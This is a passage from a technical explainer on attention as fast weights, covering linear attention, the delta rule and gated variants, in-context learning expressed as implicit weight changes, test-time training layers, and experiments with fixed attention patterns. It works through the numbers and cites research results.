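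With keys and values of 64 entries each, the fast network has 131,072 weights after 1,024 tokens. An attention head of that width has the same number of parameters when the residual stream has 512 dimensions.

This system fits Irie and Gershman's broad definition of a fast weight programmer, but it can only add weights. Schlag and colleagues contrast a memory that can revise its contents with the standard transformer, which stores "immutable pairs" of keys and values. Wen and colleagues are more concerned about efficiency, because the fast network can grow without limit. They divide more efficient kinds of attention into two groups. One group compresses the network, as linear attention does by reducing it to a single layer. The other sends each query to only some of the hidden units.

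The denominator complicates the comparison with an ordinary network. Wen and colleagues divide the values by Z_t, so the weights of their second layer depend on the query as well as the text. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the whole softmax as the activation function, so each hidden unit's activation depends on all the others. As in linear attention, appending a 1 to every value avoids both problems and leaves only a division at the end.

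The fast weights in this network are also not unique. Adding the same vector to every key multiplies all the exponentials for a given query by the same factor, which cancels when they are divided by their sum. Li and colleagues measured the size of this shared component in a pretrained vision transformer. Over 5,000 images, the average of the keys was about half as long as a typical key, whereas in a randomly initialised model the ratio was 0.07. The first layer of the pretrained model's fast network therefore contains a large component that has no effect on the head's output.

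Li and colleagues argue that linear attention cannot reuse the weights of a softmax model because it has only one dynamic layer, while softmax attention has two. To test this, they replaced the attention in a pretrained vision transformer with alternatives that need less computation and trained only the newly added parameters. The original model scored 72.05 per cent. Linear attention scored 3.71 per cent, and a two-layer fast network, adapted to each input by gradient steps, scored 65.98 per cent.

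The gap between those two figures overstates the benefit of a second layer. The linear version had no new parameters to train, and its score rose to 24.39 when Li and colleagues added 0.3 million. A one-layer fast network with a gate, also with 0.3 million new parameters, scored 61.95, so most of the gain did not come from the second layer. When they fine-tuned all the parameters, linear attention reached 63.30 and the two-layer network reached 68.14.

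### The context as a change to the next layer

Language models can learn a task from examples in their prompt while their parameters stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it has led many of them to look for a hidden change of weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, locate one in the feed-forward layer that follows attention. Their result concerns a single position in the text, and they call the token there the query token x.

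Let A(x) be the attention layer's output at that position when the model sees x alone, and A(C, x) its output when a context C comes first. The difference is

D = A(C, x) − A(x)

The feed-forward layer begins by multiplying its input by a stored matrix W. We want to remove the context and change W so that the product stays the same:

(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(C, x)

Subtracting W A(x) from both sides leaves ΔW A(x) = W D. The following matrix satisfies this condition:

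ΔW = W D A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|²

When ΔW multiplies A(x), the factor A(x)ᵀA(x) equals |A(x)|² and cancels the denominator, which leaves W D. The later parts of the feed-forward layer therefore receive the same numbers as before and produce the same output. The formula requires only that A(x) is not zero. ΔW has rank one because it is the outer product of two vectors.

For example, let W = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], A(x) = (1, 0) and A(C, x) = (1, 1). Then D = (0, 1), W D = (2, 1) and ΔW = [[2, 0], [1, 0]]. The original matrix with the context gives W(1, 1) = (3, 1). The changed matrix W + ΔW = [[3, 2], [1, 1]] gives the same result without the context, when it multiplies (1, 0).

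Many other changes would work. In this example, the first column of ΔW must be (2, 1), but the second can be anything because the second entry of A(x) is zero. Dherin and colleagues choose the change whose entries have the smallest sum of squares, and prove that this choice is unique. This change doesn't alter W's effect on any vector perpendicular to A(x).

The derivation so far ignores the residual connection, by which the attention layer's output also bypasses the feed-forward layer. Changing W does not affect that path, so the sum would still lack D. Adding D to the bias, a vector of constants at the end of the feed-forward layer, corrects this. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) proves a version for standard blocks with residual connections and layer normalisation, at any position and any depth. The current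 version of the paper by Dherin and colleagues also covers residual connections and stacked blocks. The same calculation works for deeper models because, once the changed first block gives the same output as the original with context, the second block receives the right input.

Innocenti and Achour tested their formula on five-block transformers that had learned to fit linear functions from examples in the input. The two calculations agreed closely. Innocenti and Achour also compared the directions of the weight changes. Within a block, the changes for different positions formed a pattern that looked similar from block to block, but the changes for the last token showed no consistent relation across blocks.

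Many current language models have no bias to absorb D. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) solves this for Google's Gemma models by changing a trainable scale in the normalisation step after the feed-forward layer. The researchers asked a small Gemma 3 model for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot, then removed the prompt and changed the weights instead. In 32-bit arithmetic, the changed model produced the same tokens as the original model with the prompt. In a 16-bit format, 87.5 per cent of tokens matched, and a more stable formula raised this to 100 per cent.

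### A separate change for every query

The matrix ΔW depends on the query token through both A(x) and D. Continuing the example, suppose a second token x′ has A(x′) = (0, 1) and A(C, x′) = (0, 2). The matrix made for x, [[3, 2], [1, 1]], turns (0, 1) into (2, 1), which is what the original matrix gives without any context, but the correct result with the context is W(0, 2) = (4, 2).

The single change [[2, 2], [1, 1]] would work for both tokens. Suppose, however, that a third token's attention output is (1, 1) both with and without the context. Its change must map (1, 1) to zero, but the shared matrix maps it to (4, 2). The first two tokens determine all four entries of the matrix, so no single matrix works for all three. In general, one matrix can work for every query only if W D is a linear function of A(x) across all queries, and softmax attention does not guarantee this.

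Linear attention shows how this change differs from the state. Dherin and colleagues work out that, without a softmax,

ΔW = W S_C q_x A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|²

where S_C is the state that the context alone produces, and q_x is the query vector for x. The same S_C answers every query, whereas the change to W still depends on x.

In their Gemma experiment, Goldwaser and colleagues therefore recalculated all the changes for each new token to absorb the prompt and the text so far. They warn that reusing one token's changes to generate several tokens would give wrong results. The model's stored parameters stay the same throughout, and a change made for one token does not carry over to the next.

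A single approximate weight change can work for many queries. Dherin and colleagues computed the exact changes for up to 100 sample queries with the same context, then found the single matrix that reproduced their effects with the least squared error. This matrix became more accurate on queries outside the sample as the sample grew. The test used a one-block transformer on linear regression, where a single matrix is more likely to work than on varied text.

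### What the algebra leaves open

The rank-one result guarantees that, for one token, a small, explicit change to the weights can replace the context. It does not imply that the model performs anything like this change, and Dherin and colleagues agree. They call the updates "implicit" because the weight change belongs to a different computation that the hardware never carries out, and they describe D as an analytical tool for measuring what the context contributes.

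The result holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of a model that has not yet been trained and so has not learned to learn from examples. Dherin and colleagues note that a recurrent network could also replace the attention layer. Because the result is so general, it cannot show whether a model learns well from its context.

The conversion also cannot show where in the model the context has its effect. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that infinitely many updates would give the same output. In theory, a change to the final layer alone could absorb the entire context, although they found practical problems with this. They spread the changes over all the layers to keep each one small. Their method must first run the model with the full context to get the activations that the changes should reproduce, so it cannot explain how the model computed those activations.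 They list as a limitation that a transformer need not execute such an algorithm just because the conversion is possible.

Dherin and colleagues also interpret the weight changes as learning, since the successive changes have the form of gradient descent steps as the context grows one token at a time. They acknowledge that any sequence of additions can take this form, given a suitable loss for each step. Their sequence is distinctive because each step measures how much one more token changes the attention layer's output. For linear attention with specially chosen weights, they show that the steps together equal one step of ordinary least-squares learning, so a transformer could in principle implement gradient descent this way.

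Their simplest experiment compares the two calculations in a ten-layer transformer, where the outputs of the blocks agree to about one part in a million. Since the theorem already implies agreement, this tests the arithmetic and the code. In a more informative experiment, they gave a pretrained transformer examples of a linear function in its context, and separately fine-tuned its feed-forward weights on the same examples. The two procedures reduced the error in similar ways, and the implicit weight changes pointed in similar directions to those from fine-tuning. This result wasn't guaranteed, so it is evidence that the implicit changes track the task, at least in linear regression.

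In a third experiment, Dherin and colleagues measured how much each additional example altered the implicit change. With attention, each example's effect shrank smoothly towards zero, while in a recurrent network the effects remained erratic. The researchers suggest that this explains why recurrent networks learn less well from context. Part of the difference may have a simpler cause, since softmax attention takes an average, and a new item usually moves an average less when there are already many items in it.

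The argument for this approach is that an equivalent description can be useful even if no machine carries it out. Dherin and colleagues compare it to using continuous equations to study step-by-step optimisation. They also point to existing methods that edit a fact in a language model with a rank-one change to a feed-forward matrix, or steer a model by adding a vector to its activations. Their formula contains both kinds of change, and they suggest that these methods act on the mechanism by which models adapt to context. The resemblance is weak evidence for this suggestion, because a rank-one matrix can produce any desired change in a layer's response to a single vector.

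### A code across the heads

Another fast-weight reading, which also works with softmax, starts from the effective connection C_ij. This connection combines the heads' fixed matrices using one mixing weight, A^h_ij, from each head. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, treat the list of mixing weights as a code that selects a linear map. Schlag and colleagues list "hypernetworks" as a later name for fast weight programmers.

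Suppose a layer has two heads. The first head's fixed matrix copies a two-dimensional vector, and the second head's matrix swaps the vector's entries. The code (0.9, 0.1) selects the map [[0.9, 0.1], [0.1, 0.9]], which turns (1, 0) into (0.9, 0.1). The code (0.1, 0.9) selects [[0.1, 0.9], [0.9, 0.1]], which turns the same vector into (0.1, 0.9). With the same parameters, the layer mostly copies the vector in the first case and mostly swaps its entries in the second.

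W_Q and W_K produce the codes, and W_O and W_V determine which map belongs to each code. The softmax affects only how the layer computes a code, so this reading needs neither an infinite feature map nor a growing network. Unlike the rank-one change, it describes the layer in terms of quantities the model uses. Each A^h_ij appears in the ordinary forward pass, so a researcher can record it or replace it to see what happens.

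The fast weights in this reading are much more restricted than a general matrix. In a layer with twelve heads and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, C_ij has 589,824 entries, and twelve numbers determine all of them. The softmax restricts those numbers further, because each head's weights into a position must add up to one. The selected map is also not a memory in the way S_t is, because it applies to one pair of positions and the layer computes a new code for the next pair.

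This identity, too, holds for an untrained model, since any layer with several heads produces such codes. A stronger claim would be that training leads a model to use similar codes whenever it performs the same operation, even on unfamiliar material. The algebra doesn't show whether this is true, so a researcher would have to record the codes in a trained model and check whether they predict which operation an input requires, including for combinations of operations absent from training.

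## Experiments on what a fast-weight memory can store

If linear attention is a fast weight programmer, its memory should have a limited capacity. With d-dimensional keys, it can hold at most d unrelated associations without interference, however long the text is. Softmax attention should not have this limit because it keeps every key and value. Researchers have tested this prediction on artificial tasks, and much of the later work on linear attention tries to make better use of its fixed-size memory.

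### The capacity limit

Suppose a head without a feature map has stored t pairs, and every key has length one. Reading the state with one of the stored keys gives

S_t k_i = v_i + Σ_{j≠i} v_j (k_jᵀ k_i)

The sum on the right is the interference. It is zero for every choice of values only if all the other keys are orthogonal to k_i, and a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions. With a feature map, the limit is the number of features.

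Schlag and colleagues tested this in 2021 by training small models on a retrieval task. Each model read a list of random key-value pairs, then received one of the keys and had to return its value. Because the query came after the list, the model could not single out the relevant pair while reading. Keys had 64 dimensions. The researchers trained a separate model for each list length, from 20 to 600 pairs in steps of 20.

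Linear attention with the map elu(x) + 1, which turns 64 dimensions into 64 features, began to make errors at about 60 pairs. The researchers also designed a map that produces more features. For a vector with two entries, it computes four products:

r(x_1) r(x_2),  r(−x_1) r(x_2),  r(x_1) r(−x_2),  r(−x_1) r(−x_2)

Here r replaces negative numbers with zero. At most one of the products is above zero, depending on the signs of x_1 and x_2, so the map puts keys from different quadrants of the plane at right angles. Three versions of this map turn 64 dimensions into 128, 256 and 384 features, and errors appeared in each version as the number of pairs approached its number of features. Softmax attention did best throughout, although it had trouble converging fully with more than 500 keys.

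The number of features sets only an upper limit on how much the memory can store. Schlag and colleagues also tried the Performer's feature map, which approximates the softmax with randomly drawn features. Even with 512 random draws, which give 1,024 features, it never reached zero error. They consider the random sampling its main drawback, because sampling adds variance to the output.

### The delta rule

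A memory that only adds has a second weakness, which can appear long before it is full, because the head has no way to replace an old value. The earlier two-pair example ended with the state S_2 = [[2, 0], [1, 3]], which returns (2, 1) for the key k_1 = (1, 0). If the head now writes the value (0, 5) under the same key, the state returns the sum of the two values, (2, 6).

The delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960, solves this by treating each write as the correction of an error. For a new pair, the error of the current memory is

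L(S) = ½ |S k_t − v_t|²

Its gradient with respect to S is (S k_t − v_t) k_tᵀ. One step of gradient descent from S_{t−1}, with step size β_t, therefore gives

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ

The head reads what the memory returns for the new key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value. In the version by Schlag and colleagues, the layer computes the write strength β_t, between 0 and 1, from the current token. The slow weights also produce the target v_t, so the model doesn't need to be given correct answers while it runs, unlike Hinton and Plaut's fast weights. When the memory is a matrix of zeros and β_t = 1, the update adds v_t k_tᵀ. An additive head adds this same term at every step, regardless of what the memory already holds.

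Multiplying the updated state by k_t shows what the head will now read:

S_t k_t = S_{t−1} k_t + β_t |k_t|² (v_t − S_{t−1} k_t)

If the key has length one, a write strength of 1 makes the memory return exactly v_t for that key, and a strength of 0.5 moves the returned value halfway from its old value to v_t. In the example above, after a full-strength write of (0, 5) under k_1, reading with k_1 returns (0, 5), and reading with k_2 = (0, 1) still returns (0, 3).

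Overlapping keys are harder to handle. Suppose a third token has the unit-length key k_3 = (0.6, 0.8) and the value v_3 = (1, 1). Before the write, the state already returns (1.2, 3.0) for this key.

| Key | Value written | Reading before the third write | After an additive write | After a full-strength delta write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k_1 = (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2.6, 1.6) | (1.88, −0.2) |
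| k_2 = (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (0.8, 3.8) | (−0.16, 1.4) |
| k_3 = (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 1) | (1.2, 3.0) | (2.2, 4.0) | (1, 1) |

The delta rule stores the newest pair exactly, but here it disturbs the two older pairs more than the additive rule does. No update could have preserved all three. Since k_3 is 0.6 k_1 + 0.8 k_2, any matrix that returns the first two values must return 0.6 v_1 + 0.8 v_2 = (1.2, 3.0) for k_3. The delta rule therefore gives priority to recent information when there is a conflict, but does not raise the memory's capacity. If v_3 had been (1.2, 3.0), the correction would have been zero and the third pair would have used no capacity, which is why the limit of d applies to unrelated pairs.

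Schlag and colleagues tested whether a memory can replace stored values separately from how many it can hold. Their second task made 40 writes to 20 keys. Many keys therefore received a new value, and the model had to return the latest one. The feature map gave 128 features, far more than 20 keys need. The additive rule still failed, while the delta rule learned the task and did better than two versions of an earlier update rule.

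They then trained language models on WikiText-103, a collection of long Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The small models had 16 key dimensions per head and a context of 256 tokens, well beyond the capacity limit. An ordinary transformer reached a test perplexity of 34.1, linear attention with additive writes 38.3, and the same linear model with the delta rule 35.5. The delta rule closed two thirds of the gap. In models about twice as large, the corresponding scores were 29.6, 33.0 and 31.5, so it closed less than half.

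The difference grew when the models carried their memory across stretches of text without a limit. The additive model's perplexity rose above 260, while the delta model's was 29.4. Transformer-XL, which stores activations from earlier stretches, reached 25.5, but it used about 48 times as much stored state as the delta model. When the researchers cut its stored state to the same size as the delta model's, its perplexity was 65.5.

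### Gates for forgetting, erasing and writing

The delta rule can correct an association only when a similar key comes up again. It cannot quickly clear the memory when, for instance, the text changes subject. Later layer designs add gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token.

Gated DeltaNet multiplies the whole state by one number, α_t, before each delta write:

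S̄_t = α_t S_{t−1}

S_t = S̄_t + β_t (v_t − S̄_t k_t) k_tᵀ

Kimi Delta Attention, from the Kimi Linear architecture of 2025, gives each key dimension its own decay rate. The first line becomes S̄_t = S_{t−1} D_t, where D_t is a diagonal matrix of decay factors, and the second line stays the same. With the state [[2, 0], [1, 3]], a Gated DeltaNet decay of 0.5 halves the readings at both k_1 and k_2. Kimi Delta Attention can use the factors 1 and 0.5, which keep (2, 1) at k_1 and reduce (0, 3) to (0, 1.5) at k_2.

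In both layers, β_t still controls two things at once, the removal of old content and the writing of new content. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, separate them with an erase gate b_t and a write gate w_t, each with one number per dimension:

S_t = S̄_t + (w_t ⊙ v_t − S̄_t (b_t ⊙ k_t)) k_tᵀ

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Suppose the head writes v = (4, 5) under k_1, with no decay, b = (1, 1) and w = (1, 0). The reading at k_1 changes from (2, 1) to (4, 0), because the head erases the whole old value but writes only the first entry of the new one. With a single β, the result would lie on the line between (2, 1) and (4, 5).

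To test whether the gates had made the delta rule unnecessary, Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained a control model with the same number of parameters and the same kinds of gates, but additive writes. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was only slightly worse, at 16.28 instead of 15.90. The delta rule's corrections to the memory mattered more when the task required one exact item. On a test that hides a long random identifier in 2,000 tokens of other text, the control model's accuracy was 72.1 per cent, compared with 89.8 per cent for the model with the delta rule.

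Developers use layers of this family in released models. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, cite Nemotron-H and Qwen3.5 as large hybrids, which consist mostly of linear attention layers with a few softmax layers in between. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter Mamba-Codestral uses a related layer, Mamba-2. Its state decays, but it does not subtract what the memory already returns.

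### Comparison with softmax attention

Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, trained models of about 350 million parameters with each of these layers, using the same data and about 15 billion tokens. Their hybrids generally had one softmax layer in every three. The table gives each model's final loss on held-out text (lower is better) with the better of two optimisers.

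| Layer | Linear layers only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 2.334 | 2.299 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 2.397 | 2.321 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 2.290 | 2.273 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 2.415 | 2.345 |

The transformer with only softmax attention had a loss of 2.349, and every hybrid at least matched it. At this scale, a fixed-size memory therefore doesn't prevent a model from predicting ordinary text well. Cerruti and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. They also found that the best learning rate depended on the layer and the optimiser, so using the same learning rate for every design can put one at a disadvantage.

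Gated DeltaNet-2 comes last here, although its designers at NVIDIA reported that it beat Kimi Delta Attention in models of 1.3 billion parameters. *One Token, Many Lessons* (Song and Chen, 2026) also reports a lower perplexity for Kimi Delta Attention than for Gated DeltaNet-2 at 340 million parameters (11.12 against 11.62). The separate gates may need larger models or more training to help, since the NVIDIA models were trained on 100 billion tokens instead of 15 billion. Differences in tuning could also explain the results, and these experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

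Average loss can hide failures of recall, because predicting most words in a text does not require retrieving an exact item from far back. Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared their models with a transformer of the same size on both average loss and recall. Their hybrid model added softmax attention over the latest 2,000 tokens.

| Test | Softmax transformer | Gated DeltaNet-2 alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
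| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 19.2 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| TriviaQA, general-knowledge questions (%) | 58.1 | 61.4 | 62.4 |
| FDA, extracting facts from documents (%) | 54.8 | 20.0 | 54.7 |
| Average of six recall tasks, including these two (%) | 38.1 | 29.9 | 42.3 |

The model with a fixed-size state does well on trivia questions, perhaps because it can often answer them from its slow weights. When the answer must come from the document, it is far less accurate than the transformer. The hybrid's softmax layers restore almost all of the lost accuracy, which is the main reason for keeping some of them.

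But the recall tasks used inputs of at most 2,000 tokens, so the hybrid's softmax window covered the whole text. Results were mixed on texts longer than the window. In the simplest search for a single hidden item in 8,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet-2 alone scored 97.8 per cent and the hybrid only 27.4. The hybrid may have learned to rely on its window instead of its state. With several competing keys in 4,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 48.0 per cent and Gated DeltaNet-2 alone 37.8. The transformer scored zero on the 8,000-token search, but it had trained on texts of only 4,000 tokens, so that score does not measure what softmax attention can store.

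Comparisons are fairer when models are trained on longer contexts. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter models and measured their loss on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Gated DeltaNet did increasingly worse than full softmax attention as the context grew, as one would expect if more associations had to share the same space.

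Adding softmax layers to a linear-attention model gives up part of its speed advantage. Cerruti and colleagues found that a training step on sequences of 32,000 tokens took 3.37 seconds with softmax attention, 1.56 with a Gated DeltaNet hybrid and 0.96 with Gated DeltaNet alone.

### How much of the state a model uses

Since recall suffers when the state is too small, one would expect trained models to fill the space they have. Yet Nazari and Rusch found that much of it carries little. They measured this with the effective rank, which compares the sizes of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions:

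er(S) = (σ_1² + σ_2² + …) / σ_1²

Here σ_1 is the largest singular value. The effective rank is d if the state responds equally in all d directions, and close to 1 if one direction dominates. For the state [[2, 0], [1, 3]], the squared singular values are about 10.6 and 3.4, so the effective rank is 1.32 out of a possible 2. In a trained DeltaNet with 370 million parameters, the singular values had a long tail of small values.

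A lopsided state also makes reading less reliable. If the state responds weakly to a query, a small error in the query along a direction with a strong response can outweigh the correct answer. For the two-by-two state above, reading can multiply the relative error by up to 1.77, the ratio of the larger singular value to the smaller.

Nazari and Rusch then removed key dimensions and the matching query dimensions from trained models, and briefly retrained the smaller models. In a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters, removing half of the key dimensions lowered average accuracy on a set of standard language tasks from 59.4 per cent to between 57.2 and 58.3, depending on how they chose which ones to remove. Choosing at random gave 57.8. The model evidently had more memory than these tasks required.

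Recall again gave a different result. With half the key dimensions, the same model's score on a retrieval test at 4,000 tokens fell from 81.3 to 61.9 per cent, even though the researchers had chosen the dimensions by a method designed to preserve as much of the memory as possible. The hybrid Qwen3.5 9B still scored 100 per cent on that test after the same reduction in its linear layers. Its softmax layers keep exact copies of earlier keys and values, so it may hardly use the linear layers' states for retrieval. Nazari and Rusch suggest further work on whether the two kinds of layer divide the work this way. If they do, inspecting only the linear layers' states could miss the information that matters most for exact recall.

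### Test-time training layers

The delta rule performs one step of gradient descent on a single matrix. Test-time training layers extend the idea to a small neural network, whose weights change as the model reads. In the common version, known as key-value binding, the network f takes a key as input and learns to produce the matching value:

L = |f(k_t) − v_t|²

After the gradient step, the layer passes the query through the updated network f and outputs the result. Tandon and colleagues describe this as storage. Softmax attention keeps each key and value in a cache, whereas f holds the associations between them implicitly in its weights. If f is a single matrix, the layer is DeltaNet. If the layer does work as storage, a deeper network or a better optimiser should store the pairs more accurately and so improve the model.

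Liu, Elflein and colleagues dispute this in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026). They tested the LaCT layer on language modelling and on generating new views of a scene, and also studied ViTTT, a layer for image classification.

One experiment increased the number of gradient steps per update in trained models. The networks fitted the key-value pairs more closely, but task performance got worse. Another retrained models from scratch with gradient ascent, which pushes the network's output away from the value. The language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19, and the image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.34 to 79.61 per cent. Replacing the query with the key made almost no difference either, with a perplexity of 16.18 and an accuracy of 79.18 per cent. Finally, a plot of queries and keys from a trained model showed that they occupied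 different regions. The network is therefore trained on keys but applied to queries that differ from them, which makes it poorly suited to looking up stored values.

To explain these results, Liu and colleagues rewrite the layer. Suppose f ends in a linear layer, so that f(x) = S φ(x), where S is the matrix of that layer and φ stands for everything before it. A gradient step changes S by an outer product, as in the delta rule. After t steps, the output is

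y_t = (S_0 + Σ_j g_j φ_{j−1}(k_j)ᵀ) φ_t(q_t)

Here φ_j is the earlier part of the network after step j, and g_j is the learning rate times the negative gradient of the error with respect to the network's output. The expression has the form of linear attention, with g_j in place of the value. Earlier work had shown the equivalence for a single linear layer that starts from zero. The new proof covers deeper networks and momentum, a common refinement of gradient descent.

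The rewriting makes the gradient ascent result less surprising. LaCT's error is a dot product, so g_j is proportional to v_j, and ascent only changes its sign. When the model is retrained, its slow weights can change the sign back. If the memory stores −v_j and the sign is reversed when it is read, the memory has still stored v_j. The result shows that the layer need not minimise its stated error, but it doesn't settle whether the layer holds associations.

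Similar replies apply to the other findings. The slow weights had adapted to a certain number of gradient steps, so taking more at run time might hurt performance even in a layer that really is a memory. A head that reads with its own key can still retrieve what similar tokens stored earlier. Ba and colleagues' fast-weight network used one vector as key, value and query, and Tandon and colleagues also found they could drop the separate query in a model where sliding-window attention supplied the recent context. Unlike the 2021 test, these comparisons don't separately measure recall of one exact pair.

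A layer that is linear attention can still be described as an associative memory, because linear attention is one. The proof does change which pairs we understand the memory to hold. Each pair consists of φ_{j−1}(k_j) and g_j. The pair cannot be computed from one token alone, because every gradient step also changes the earlier part of the network, which makes φ_{j−1}(k_j) depend on what the layer has already read. In LaCT, g_j still comes directly from the current token's value. With a squared error, g_j also depends on the earlier text, as in DeltaNet, which writes β_t (v_t − S_{t−1} k_t) to memory.

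The practical evidence against the storage reading is stronger. Liu and colleagues removed components one at a time until only standard linear attention remained. The full language model's perplexity was only 0.87 points lower than that of this stripped-down version. For the layers they tested, most of the benefit does not come from fitting the pairs more accurately.

Their argument concerns key-value binding, so it does not cover Tandon and colleagues' method, which does not train on a key-value error. As the model reads, it takes gradient steps on its own next-word predictions and updates feed-forward layers in the last quarter of its blocks. These updates actually change the weights, whereas the change to such layers that Dherin and colleagues described exists only in the algebra. At 3 billion parameters, the model's predictions kept up with those of full attention on contexts of up to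 128,000 tokens, and it ran 2.7 times faster at that length.

### Inspecting the state

The state can be harder to examine than a softmax head's cache, even though it stays the same size while the cache grows with the text. Every entry of the state can contain traces of the whole text, whereas each key-value pair in the cache belongs to a known position and never changes.

Individual entries of the state may also have no meaning of their own. Nazari and Rusch prove that rotating all keys and queries together does not change the output of DeltaNet or Gated DeltaNet. But a 45-degree rotation turns the state [[2, 0], [1, 3]] into [[1.41, 1.41], [−1.41, 2.83]], so the entry that was zero becomes 1.41. An entry can be interpreted like the strength of a synapse only if something in the layer distinguishes the individual key dimensions. Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet-2 do this to some extent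 by giving each dimension its own decay. So do the short convolutions that many of these layers apply to each dimension of the keys and queries. These mechanisms give each dimension a distinct role in the calculation, but a person may not be able to interpret that role.

With the keys as well as the state, one can work out how much each earlier token contributes. Under the delta rule, the weight of value v_i in the answer to a query q is

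β_i k_iᵀ (I − β_{i+1} k_{i+1} k_{i+1}ᵀ) … (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) q

where I is the identity matrix. For the three pairs in the table of readings, with the query k_1, the weights are 0.64, −0.48 and 0.6. Multiplying them by the values gives 0.64 × (2, 1) − 0.48 × (0, 3) + 0.6 × (1, 1) = (1.88, −0.2), as before. Before the third write, the weights of the first two values were 1 and 0. A delta-rule head therefore has an attention pattern too, but each write can change how the earlier tokens count. Recovering the pattern also requires the whole list of keys, which the state was meant to replace.

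Song and Chen used a related method to follow individual associations through ordinary text. They recorded the key-value pair that a layer wrote at a chosen token, then measured how far the value the state returned for that key was from the recorded value before and after each later write. In layer 9 of an 18-layer model with Kimi Delta Attention, the next write brought the returned value closer to the recorded one in 51.2 per cent of cases. In layer 18 it did so in only 30.5 per cent, and in most cases it moved the returned value further away.

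In a variant of the model where each key and value is a mixture of up to four neighbouring tokens, they also removed the chosen token's contribution to later mixtures. The share of next writes that improved the answer in layer 9 fell from 65.6 to 37.8 per cent, which is good evidence that repeating a token's information strengthens its association. The method depends on knowing which pair to look for. It can show how well a recorded association survives, but not what an unfamiliar state contains or what an association represents in the text.

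## Experiments that fix or thin out the attention pattern

An attention head can compute a different pattern for every text, but in practice its patterns may vary little. A head that always attends to the previous token, for example, has nearly the same pattern for every text. If most heads behaved like this, a transformer's connections would be almost constant, and we could treat them much like stored weights. Researchers have tested this by putting constant patterns into trained models and by training models whose patterns cannot fully adapt to the text. More recently, they have trained models to use as few connections as possible.

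### Constant patterns in BERT and its successors

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, experimented on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, three older language models in which each position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. For each head, the researchers averaged the attention pattern entry by entry over many texts, then used the resulting matrix for every input. The head still moved text-dependent values between positions, but its mixing weights no longer depended on the text.

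The researchers left the models' parameters unchanged and trained a small classifier on the activations for each of six tasks. Replacing the computed attention patterns with constant ones in every head lowered scores by 8 per cent on average. They also did this in only half of the heads, choosing those that a learned measure rated as least dependent on their computed patterns. Scores then fell little or not at all, and some rose.

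The average is 8 per cent, but the figure varies widely between tasks. The table gives the scores for the smaller RoBERTa model, which has 144 heads. For the "no attention" column, the researchers set every pattern to zero, so only the classifier combined information from different positions. The last column shows how much the constant patterns closed the gap between the scores with no attention and those with computed patterns. Its values are approximate because the scores are rounded.

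| Task | Computed patterns | Constant patterns | No attention | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Is the review positive? (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
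| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |

Several of these tasks are fairly easy without any attention, so the average loss looks small. Constant patterns do best at finding names and labelling parts of speech, where the neighbouring words usually contain the needed information. About 90 per cent of the averaged matrices put much of their weight on the token itself or its neighbours, so they can supply that information. Constant patterns do worst on MNLI, where a model has to compare words across two sentences and the relevant words can be anywhere.

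About 40 per cent of the heads put most of their weight on special markers at the start or end of the input. A constant matrix can consistently put weight on a marker only if the marker is at the same position in every input, so Hassid and colleagues fixed the position of the end marker.

The models that performed better to begin with also lost more. The drop was larger still on predicting hidden words, the task all three were originally trained on. Log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5, which multiplies perplexity by roughly 2.7 to 4.5 if the logarithms are natural. Hassid and colleagues suggest that this happened because the models were too specialised in the task to adapt, rather than because the task needs more attention. As evidence, they report that log perplexity rose by only 0.44 for ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task. But ELECTRA started at 3.51, while the others started at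 about 2, so it had less performance to lose.

Some of the drop in performance may also come from the averaging. Suppose a head attends only to position 3 on half of all texts and only to position 7 on the other half. Its average pattern puts a weight of 0.5 on each position, which the head never does on any text. Hassid and colleagues accept that a better constant matrix might make the drop smaller.

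### Newer language models

Averaging does least harm to heads whose patterns hardly vary, and Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, chose heads on that basis. They trained models with 124 million and 1 billion parameters to predict the next token. Halfway through training, they fixed the patterns of the least variable heads and then continued to train everything else. A fixed pattern in their models has the form

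A_ij = exp(α_j + ρ_{i−j}) / Σ_l exp(α_l + ρ_{i−l})

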